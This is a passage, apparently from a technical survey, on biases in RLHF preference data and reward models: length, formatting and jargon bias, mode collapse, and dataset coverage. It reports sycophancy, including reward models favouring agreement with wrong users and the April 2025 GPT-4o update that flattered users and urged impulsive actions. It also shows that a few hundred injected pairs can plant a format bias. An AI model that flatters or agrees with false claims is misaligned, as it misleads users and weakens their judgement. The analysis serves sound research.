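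Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted traits across whole datasets instead. Each cell below gives the figure for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

| Dataset | Judge | Average words | With a list | With bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, about 50,000 votes | Visitors | 192, 160 | 38.8%, 31.7% | 7.6%, 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval, about 170,000 comparisons | GPT-4 | 325, 239 | 61.7%, 50.0% | 42.8%, 16.8% |
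| UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs | GPT-4 | 198, 175 | 34.5%, 27.9% | 3.2%, 2.6% |

Totals like these are quick to produce, but they don't give the win share. Among the LMArena votes, lists were seven percentage points more common in chosen responses. That could mean that 7% of pairs had a list only in the chosen response and none had one only in the rejected response, so lists won every time. It could also mean that the figures were 27% and 20%, so lists won only 57% of the time.

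GPT-4 judged both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, yet the gaps are smaller in UltraFeedback. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback's instructions had GPT-4 score helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately, and the response with the higher average was preferred. The two datasets also contain different responses, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

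Counting how often raters prefer responses with a certain trait can't show why they prefer them. If stronger models write more lists, raters who care only about content will still pick the response with the list most of the time.

### Building pairs that differ in one trait

A *counterfactual pair* is two responses with the same content that differ in the trait being tested. To test visible formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took responses that contained a kind of formatting, such as bold text, and removed it, making 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time.

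Verbosity and flattery are harder to remove from an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to magnify the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. GPT-4o also changes other things when it rewrites a text, such as the polish of the sentences, but these side effects should be roughly equal in the two rewrites.

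The pairs are still imperfect. In one of the paper's illustrations, the short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise. The long one adds jogging for 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, and it changes stronger muscles to "muscular fortification", so it differs in detail and jargon as well as length. The appendix also prints the instruction for taking flattery out where the one for taking structure out again should be. This is probably a slip, but it would undermine the structure pairs if the researchers used that instruction.

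### Comparing the reward model with people

An unbiased reward model, according to Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, would pick each version about half the time. But readers may have good reason to prefer a list, and then indifference would be a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used people as the standard. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two rates:

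skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the magnified version higher
miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the majority's

Ideally, miscalibration is zero and skew equals the rate at which people choose the magnified version.

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork data. Averaged over length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, their preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. People chose the longer version 34% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. Both favoured lists about 90% of the time, so the reward models' strong preference for lists is not a fault when judged against human choices.

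Reward models can favour a feature about as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. On flattery prompts, which each expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", the reward models picked the flattering reply slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. For lists, miscalibration was only 12.6%, but two judges who each picked the list 89.5% of the time without reading the question would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a shared preference for lists, so the result is weak evidence that the reward models can recognise when a list is unsuitable.

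The human judgements are an unreliable standard for some traits. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs, whereas three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. Raters could also vote for a tie, which lowers their figures, but a two-to-one majority is still weak evidence when agreement is this low. The evidence on jargon is stronger, since the raters were unanimous about twice as often as for length and the majority rejected jargon in four pairs out of five. On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, but the raters for that trait were three of the paper's own authors, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

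General-purpose models acting as judges favoured flattering replies more strongly than the reward models did. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now several generations old, picked the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### How much of the bias comes from the labels

To trace the reward models' preferences to their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how the difference in a trait between two responses correlated with which one was chosen. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper describes the traits as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this understates the conflict because the correlations have opposite signs.

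The labels can explain the reward models' preference for lists. Lists won about two-thirds of the relevant training pairs, and people also preferred them in the counterfactual test, which held the content fixed. The labels explain the preference for jargon less well, since jargon won slightly more than half of its training pairs but lost heavily in the counterfactual test. Perhaps jargon often appears in expert answers, and the reward models learned to favour the jargon itself.

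The reward models' bias towards long answers doesn't fit this explanation. In the training sample, the rejected response was longer more often than the chosen one, so a model that simply learned that imbalance would favour short answers.

One possibility is that the imbalance differs between kinds of prompt. The Skywork collection mixes ordinary comparisons with safety data, in which a short refusal often beats a long harmful answer, and with OffsetBias, a dataset built to counteract known biases. If ordinary comparisons made up 60% of the pairs, and the longer response won 65% of those but only 10% of the rest, longer responses would win 43% of all pairs, which would look like a preference for brevity. But a reward model that could recognise ordinary prompts would still learn to favour length on them, and the length test used only ordinary prompts. The paper doesn't report how often the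 longer response wins for each kind of prompt, though a developer could easily calculate this.

Another source of bias is the language model from which the reward model starts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models from a later Skywork series that shared a training pipeline but had different starting models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. The model at 43% is much smaller than the others, so size probably accounts for some of the spread, but it doesn't explain the difference between the other two, which both have eight billion parameters.

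Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. The model still chose the bold response in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so this result is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. If the preference is real, it probably came from the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on its own preference data.

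### How few biased pairs it takes

The researchers used the same filtered dataset to measure how much biased data it takes to create a format bias. They added varying numbers of pairs whose two responses differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted one as chosen, and trained a new reward model on each mixture. The table shows how often each model chose the formatted version in the test pairs.

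| Biased pairs added | Chose the list | Chose bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14%, about 100 pairs | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35%, about 250 pairs | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70%, about 500 pairs | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to turn near-indifference to lists into a clear preference for them, but the conditions favoured this result. Only the formatting could explain the labels in the added pairs, and the filtering had removed every pair in which a plain answer beat a list. In an ordinary dataset, such pairs would work against this preference.

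But ordinary data can produce an even stronger bias. Without the filtering, UltraFeedback gave a reward model that chose lists in 92.5% of test pairs and bold in 89%, although bold appeared in only 3.2% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses and 2.6% of its rejected ones. A developer who saw those counts would probably have dismissed the difference, so the counterfactual test is worth running even when the counts look harmless.

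The bias also carried over to the tuned models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had a Llama model write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The tuned model wrote more lists and bold text than before, even when the reward model had learned from the filtered data. Format is easier to change than quality, and a small advantage for one format can lead a tuned model to use that format routinely, as the example of lists and prose showed.

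Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses strengthened the bias. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model was already about as biased as one trained in a single pass on 60,000. Some of these runs used reward models trained on data with 0.35% or 0.7% biased pairs, although the main comparison used 0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists. The researchers also replaced the reference model after each round, which lets a bias build from one round to the next. PPO also produced more formatting than single-pass DPO, but its initial KL penalty was only a tenth as strong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

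### Biases in newer reward models

By 2026, developers had known about length bias for years, and some had curated their data to remove it. Fein and colleagues tested whether this had worked, using school maths problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newest models preferred it less often when it was padded, so the attempts to remove a preference for length seem to have created a bias against it.

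All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one stated confidently.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them. To measure excessive agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, the reward model would favour agreeing with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

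| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute for AI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The Allen Institute's model scores almost perfectly when the user is right, but it would also have favoured most of the wrong suggestions. A developer testing for sycophancy needs both columns, because a reward model that penalised all agreement would score well on the wrong suggestions but fail on the right ones.

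### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

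OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

The company didn't publish its weights, but invented ones can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose that flattery lowers a reply's score by 0.3 points on the primary signal and raises it by 0.5 points on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14 points. If its weight falls to 60%, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.02 points, and training begins to favour it. Neither signal has changed, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. A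 developer would have to run the counterfactual pairs on the combined reward.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy would have remained without the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI has not described a run that left out only the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is plausible.

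OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The new model did well on automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the replies, so it was very unlikely to expose a fault in that signal. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

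### Do people prefer to be flattered?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for flattery in personal advice by measuring how often they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one such post, described by The Decoder, the writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

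The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that also either endorsed or criticised their conduct.

In the live chats, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet across the three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again for similar questions.

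Each participant saw only one kind of chatbot, so the experiments did not produce preference pairs, but the ratings can be roughly converted into a win rate. In the live chats, the average quality ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.46 points on the seven-point scale, and the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen endorsing chat would score higher than a critical one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% win rate that led to 98% lists at β = 0.1 in the example of lists and prose. A mild preference for endorsement could therefore be enough to produce a model that almost always endorses.

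The experiments had no neutral condition, so they compare endorsement with criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results so far don't show that people prefer flattery to a tactful, neutral answer, or to one that expresses sympathy before disagreeing.

### When flattery is a fault in the data

If a rater prefers a reply because it agrees with a false statement, the label is wrong by the developer's own standard of accuracy. Fein and colleagues used questions of this kind, and a developer can find such errors by checking the answers.

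Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, judge whether praise is excessive by considering the quality of the work and the user's expected ability. By that standard, enthusiasm about a beginner's first program may be fair, but the same words to a professional would be flattery. A rater who sees only the prompt and two replies often can't tell whether the praise is fair.

Advice about a quarrel is the hardest case because, as with the LMArena votes against refusals, the label may accurately record what the user liked. But the user may be worse off later, and the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the advice. The developer has used a measure of immediate satisfaction as a measure of good advice.

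Who gives the rating matters, because hired raters usually judge replies to somebody else, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the person the reply flatters. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, onlookers chose the flattering reply only about half the time. Participants in the *Science* study, who were defending their own conduct or imagining that they were, tended to favour replies that endorsed it. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a developer could test whether the rater's role matters by having users and onlookers judge the same pairs of replies. If only the users preferred flattery, the developer would have reason to give their ratings less weight on questions about their own conduct.

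Raters who mostly prefer substance to flattery may still train a model to flatter. *The State of HUMAINE*, from the research-recruitment company Prolific, draws on more than 100,000 comparisons the company collected. It finds that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that their pooled judgements still teach models sycophancy. This is possible because flattery can be added to a substantive reply. If it raises the score even slightly and takes nothing away from the substance, the highest-scoring reply contains both.

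A developer can reduce flattery without making a model cold. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies separately from their verdict on the user's conduct. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsing their conduct affected both. A useful preference pair for reducing flattery would therefore contain two equally warm replies, only one of which tells the user they should apologise.

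## Checking whether labels reward familiar wording

A tuned model can give a good answer to a request and then give nearly the same answer to everyone else who makes it. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, after the statistical mode, the most common value in a distribution. A rater comparing two responses can't see it, because each response may be fine and the repetition appears only across many conversations. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with five requests for a joke about coffee that all produced the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

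The repetition is easy to count in the names of fictional characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and calculated how often two characters picked at random from a model's output shared a first name. With an ordinary prompt, the average was 7.3%, about what one would get by picking every name at random from a list of 14. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for a total of 20,000 stories, with no further instructions. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories and a lighthouse in 51.2%, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

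### From a mild preference to a single answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the problem to *typicality bias* in preference data, meaning that raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. They draw on psychological findings that people come to like what they have met often, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. A language model supplies a convenient measure of familiarity, since its first stage of training taught it to give typical text a high probability. The paper therefore splits the score that a reward model learns into two parts:

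s(x, y) = s_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

Here s_true is the response's true quality, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, familiarity has no effect on the score. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher score.

RLHF's ideal model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(s/β). The familiarity part of the score contributes a factor of e^((α/β) log π₀), which is just π₀ raised to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the reference probability already there gives

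π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(s_true(x, y)/β)

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so it cancels. Tuning then raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them.

Suppose the reference model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and the shares become about 95%, 4% and under 1%. The chance that two people who ask for a joke hear the same one rises from 38% before tuning to 91% afterwards. At β = 1, the power is only 1.5 and the shares are 58%, 27% and 15%, so most of the damage comes from combining a moderate bias with a weak penalty for departing from the reference model.

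### What the HelpSteer ratings support

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues needed pairs of responses that were roughly equal in quality but different in familiarity. They used HelpSteer, whose raters score each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and kept 6,874 pairs whose two responses had the same correctness score. They computed each response's average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) under a model without post-training, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more predictable response also got the higher helpfulness score.

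The labels did reward familiar wording. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B measured predictability and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, each with a standard error of 0.07. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness instead of removing them. With the Llama figures, a response that was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival won about 59% of the time.

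Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since some are clumsy or badly organised. Clumsy text is also harder to predict, so part of α may be a justified preference for good writing. The regression didn't adjust for length either.

A more serious problem is that the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimate uses the average per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a reward of 0.57 times the average equals 0.57/200 times the total. The power in the formula is then 1.03 instead of 6.7, and the probabilities of the three jokes would stay at roughly 50%, 30% and 20%. Even if the jokes were ten tokens long, the probabilities would move only to 59%, 27% and 14%.

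The same estimate does predict a strong shift between kinds of answer. If half of a model's answers were one standard deviation more predictable per token than the other half, they would win 59% of comparisons. Training would amplify that preference as it did for lists over prose, and at β = 0.1 the more predictable kind would make up 97% of the model's answers. The HelpSteer ratings are therefore decent evidence that labels push a model towards conventional writing, but poor evidence that labels make it settle on one joke out of several equally conventional ones.

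The paper's broader check is weaker. Across four datasets, five models without post-training gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52–62% of pairs. This test doesn't hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Agreement was lowest, at 52–56%, on summaries that people had compared.

### When the objective does the narrowing

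Some researchers think that training would make a model's answers less varied even if raters did not prefer familiar wording. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that, without a KL penalty, a model that always gives one of several equally scored answers earns as much reward as one that varies them, so nothing in the objective protects variety. The penalty does protect it when scores are exactly equal, because the ideal model then keeps the reference model's proportions, but scores rarely are. If the first of the three jokes scored 0.1 higher than the others, enough to win 52.5% of comparisons, its share at β = 0.1 would rise from 50% to 73%.

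*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that even the ideal model is concentrated under common settings, such as a weak penalty or the same reward for every correct answer. When all correct answers earn the same reward, a correct solution that the reference model writes a hundred times less often than another remains a hundred times rarer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself, with too little exploration or too weak a penalty as only part of the explanation.

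The two accounts predict different answers will become dominant after tuning. Typicality bias should favour the answers the reference model already gave most often, while a small advantage in score can make a previously rare answer common. Developers could compare the tuned model's most frequent answers with those of its reference model, which requires little more than some sampling.

### Where in training the variety disappears

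If preference labels were the main cause of the loss of variety in models' outputs, variety should remain after supervised fine-tuning and fall when preference tuning begins. Several 2026 studies looked for this drop in open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the broadest study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from three lines of Olmo 3, all trained from the same seven-billion-parameter model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think line was trained on the worked reasoning of two other models, the Instruct line was trained on more varied examples, and the RL-Zero line went straight to reinforcement learning. The changes below are in percentage points of the original model's diversity.

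| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of Olmo 3's loss came before the model saw any preference pairs, so preference labels can't be the whole explanation. They could still be part of it, given the Instruct line's 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether human taste was responsible, because the preference pairs came largely from models. RL-Zero's 93% doesn't rule out the objective as a cause, because nothing in its training rewarded one story over another, and its stories were no better than the original model's.

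Losing some of the variety did no harm. The final Think and Instruct models beat the original in over 97% of story comparisons, and on tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop in variety came from the models no longer giving wrong answers. Variety also narrowed more in content than in vocabulary. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who only counted distinct words would have concluded that tuning had made the stories more diverse.

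In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) concludes the opposite, that DPO causes the collapse and supervised fine-tuning doesn't. The evidence is the share of factual questions for which ten sampled answers all fell into one cluster of similar wording. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, that share was 0% at the start, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO, so more than a third of the rise came before DPO. The measure also detects only total collapse, so it would miss a drop from eight kinds of answer to two. In Tülu 3, which went through both DPO and reinforcement learning, the share was only 0.5%, which suggests that the training recipe matters more than which method is used.

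A third study, *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026), used 15 tasks in which no valid answer is better than another, such as naming a random digit, and phrased each in 100 ways. Before tuning, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3's starting model favoured different numbers depending on the phrasing. After supervised fine-tuning, each model favoured the same numbers whatever the phrasing, in proportions close to those that one of the 100 phrasings had produced before tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning then made the favoured numbers even more likely. The resemblance to that one phrasing is partly a product of the method, because the researchers picked the closest match out of 100. The order of the changes is more convincing evidence, and it is consistent with fine-tuning selecting the favourites and preference tuning exaggerating them. It doesn't show whether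 the exaggeration comes from the labels or from the objective.

Supervised fine-tuning may pull a model towards the variety of its data, which would explain two results that otherwise seem to conflict. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that stories became more alike as a model saw more fine-tuning examples and fitted them more closely. They think the model picks up the limited range of subjects in its examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that more fine-tuning brought four small models closer to human variety. Some of these models started out too varied, with programs that resembled one another less than human programmers' solutions did. The fine-tuning examples were real people's survey answers and programs, which vary as much as people do.

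Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, may also contribute. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes some of the loss to them.

### Do model raters share the bias?

If an AI rater prefers predictable text, its labels could pass that preference on to the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested OLMo 2 and Zephyr at each stage of training, both as writers of very short stories and as judges of the other family's stories. The models' stories became more predictable, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. To a model from the other family, Zephyr's stories were 25% less surprising per token after that stage and 24% less after DPO. For OLMo 2, the figures were 9% and 7%.

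When the researchers asked the models which story was better, no stage of training raised the estimated preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out a rise of about five points on the most unequal pairs. OLMo 2 also slightly preferred predictable stories before any tuning, so the lack of change doesn't mean it was neutral. The study didn't measure the preferences of human raters, which are the subject of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' theory.

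Asking a judge to assess creativity may not fix the problem. The researchers paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order. Every judge reliably preferred the real story when asked which was better, but no tuned judge reliably did so when asked which was more creative. The fine-tuned version of Zephyr picked the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time.

### Elias and the limits of counting

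Hamilton and Mimno searched for the source of the lighthouse stories in the published training data of OLMo 3, one of their four models. The names are rare in its pretraining text. "Elara", for instance, appears about once per million words in the pretraining fiction, but 1,221 times per million in the generated stories. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 used any of the 11 words. The share of stories using at least one of them was 3.0% in the supervised examples, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

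Typicality bias doesn't explain the preference for Elias well if familiarity means being common in ordinary text, because sharpening that distribution should produce more common names. It could still explain how the preference grew if supervised fine-tuning had introduced it first. The rising proportions are suggestive, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen responses in the DPO pairs. Without the rejected responses, nobody can calculate how often responses with these names won, and the names might have been just as common there. Hamilton and Mimno guess that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill much of the story data, leaving the harmless lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

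### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Raising the temperature is a poor way to get more variety from a finished model. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Across 14 models, they found that good but unlikely next tokens are ranked among nonsensical ones. A higher temperature makes both more likely, and an error at any step can spoil the rest of the answer.

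Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes the prompt instead. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The reasoning is that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but for this request that response is a varied list. The stated probabilities are meant to bring the list closer to the range the model learned in pretraining. The table gives average diversity scores, where 100 means completely unrelated answers, with a judge model's quality scores in brackets.

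| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (61.9) | 18.3 (61.2) | 21.9 (61.0) |
| Stories | 22.2 (59.3) | 29.6 (56.9) | 34.7 (56.5) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (84.0) | 58.8 (82.8) | 62.5 (82.8) |

Most of the improvement came from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, this produced a gain of 28.8 points, and including probabilities added another 3.7. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities in stories. On a four-point scale for diversity, separate requests scored 2.74, a plain list scored 2.76, and a list with probabilities scored 3.06.

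Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers in one prompt produced a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. A developer who needs varied candidate responses could therefore start by simply asking for many answers at once. A similar instruction produced Community Alignment's varied responses.

Both prompts work only within a single conversation, so they can't stop thousands of separate users from getting the same list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues addressed this by counting how often names were used across stories. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes several sets of names with probabilities. A program then favours sets it has seldom used. The chance of two characters sharing a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the overused names worked much less well, because the models overused other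 names instead, and fewer of their names belonged to real people.

### Choosing rare responses for the preference pairs

Neither prompt changes the model's weights or the data behind them. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes both by selecting different responses for the preference pairs. The model generates many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Responses within a set distance of the top score form one pool, and those within the same distance of the bottom score form another. The chosen response is the rarest in the top pool, and the rejected response is the most common in the bottom pool. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words, or another model's rating. The model is then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

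In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, it called more than 10% of them Astrid. Training with DPO on fresh responses at each step made the repetition worse. DivPO, run in the same way, produced attributes that were up to 45.6% more varied than DPO's. The paper also reports a 74.6% gain in story diversity with similar win rates. However, one of its writing tasks asked only for five keywords for a story with a given title, not for the story itself.

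In the formula, DivPO gives the data a negative α. With α = −0.05 and β = 0.1, the power is 0.5 and the three jokes would have probabilities of 42%, 32% and 26%, which is more even than in the reference model. With α = −0.2, the rarest joke would become the most common, so developers need to measure the resulting variety instead of assuming that a more negative α is better.

DivPO also uses a reward model's scores to select good rare responses. If that model was trained on ratings from people who preferred familiar wording, it will give unusual responses lower scores, and the top-scoring pool from which DivPO picks rare responses will contain only conventional answers. Measuring α in the reward model's scores for responses that careful readers consider equally good would show how serious this bias is.

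## Measuring what a dataset covers

Developers use the tests for length, flattery and familiar wording to check for faults they already suspect. Someone who receives an unfamiliar dataset first has to find out which requests, answers and people it contains. Most available measures show how varied the data are, but they can measure coverage only once the developer has written down who will use the model and for what.

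### Counting prompts

The simplest measure sorts prompts into categories, such as topics or languages, and compares the dataset with the requests the model will receive:

shortfall in a category = (its share of the intended use) / (its share of the prompts)

If planning tasks will make up 20% of requests but are only 4% of the prompts, the shortfall is 20/4, or 5. If some requests will be in Hindi but the dataset is all in English, the shortfall for Hindi is infinite. The coverage coefficient is the same kind of ratio, applied to responses.

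Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a Llama model to sort the prompts of open DPO datasets into 12 categories. Requests for information made up 51% of the prompts in HelpSteer2, 49% in UltraFeedback, 38% in TuluDPO (a mixture of about 273,000 pairs) and 37% in ORPO (a mixture of about 44,000). Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up only 2–6% each. Having so few editing prompts would matter much more for an assistant that mostly edits documents than for one that mostly answers questions.

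The number of prompts can matter as well as the share. Maths made up 29% of ORPO, or about 13,000 prompts, and 17% of TuluDPO, or about 46,000. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that TuluDPO did better in maths because it had more maths prompts, but the results were mixed. Both of their main test models scored higher with TuluDPO on MATH, the harder test, and higher with ORPO on GSM8K, a set of school problems.

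Category shares also depend on the classifier. Elsewhere, the same paper puts information seeking at 49% of TuluDPO and maths at 5%, which conflicts with the 38% and 17% above. A developer should therefore read a sample from each category before relying on its share. The sample also shows how varied the category is, since a thousand health prompts could all be about dieting.

A different approach counts wording instead of topics. Song and colleagues, in their study of whether to spend a budget on prompts or responses, proposed a single number for the diversity of prompts:

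d = r × mᵖ

The score d equals r × m^p, where m is the number of prompts and r is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens divided by the total number of such pairs. The researchers set p to 0.5 for HH-RLHF, which makes each additional prompt count for less. A random set of 12,000 prompts scored 18.86, and dividing by the square root of 12,000 (109.5) gives an r of about 17%. When the researchers instead chose half of the prompts for their low overlap with the others, r rose to about 18% and d to 19.75.

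Duplicating prompts lowers d, as it should. Copying every prompt once doubles m but halves r, so d falls by 29%. But if a developer adds a French version of every English prompt, r stays roughly the same and d rises by about 41%, although the dataset contains no new kind of request. A few prompts full of typing errors may also raise d more than prompts that cover a new subject in ordinary words.

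Song and colleagues report that the reward of the tuned model rose linearly with d. Predictions from d had about half the typical error of predictions from the number of prompts. However, the datasets in this test ranged from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, and performance levelled off as they grew. Any measure that also levels off would fit better than a raw count, so the square root may account for most of the improvement. The comparison between the two sets of 12,000 prompts is a fairer test of wording because it holds the size fixed. The more varied prompts raised reward scores in five of six settings, but the changes ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points, so the evidence that varied wording helps is weak.

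### Counting different responses

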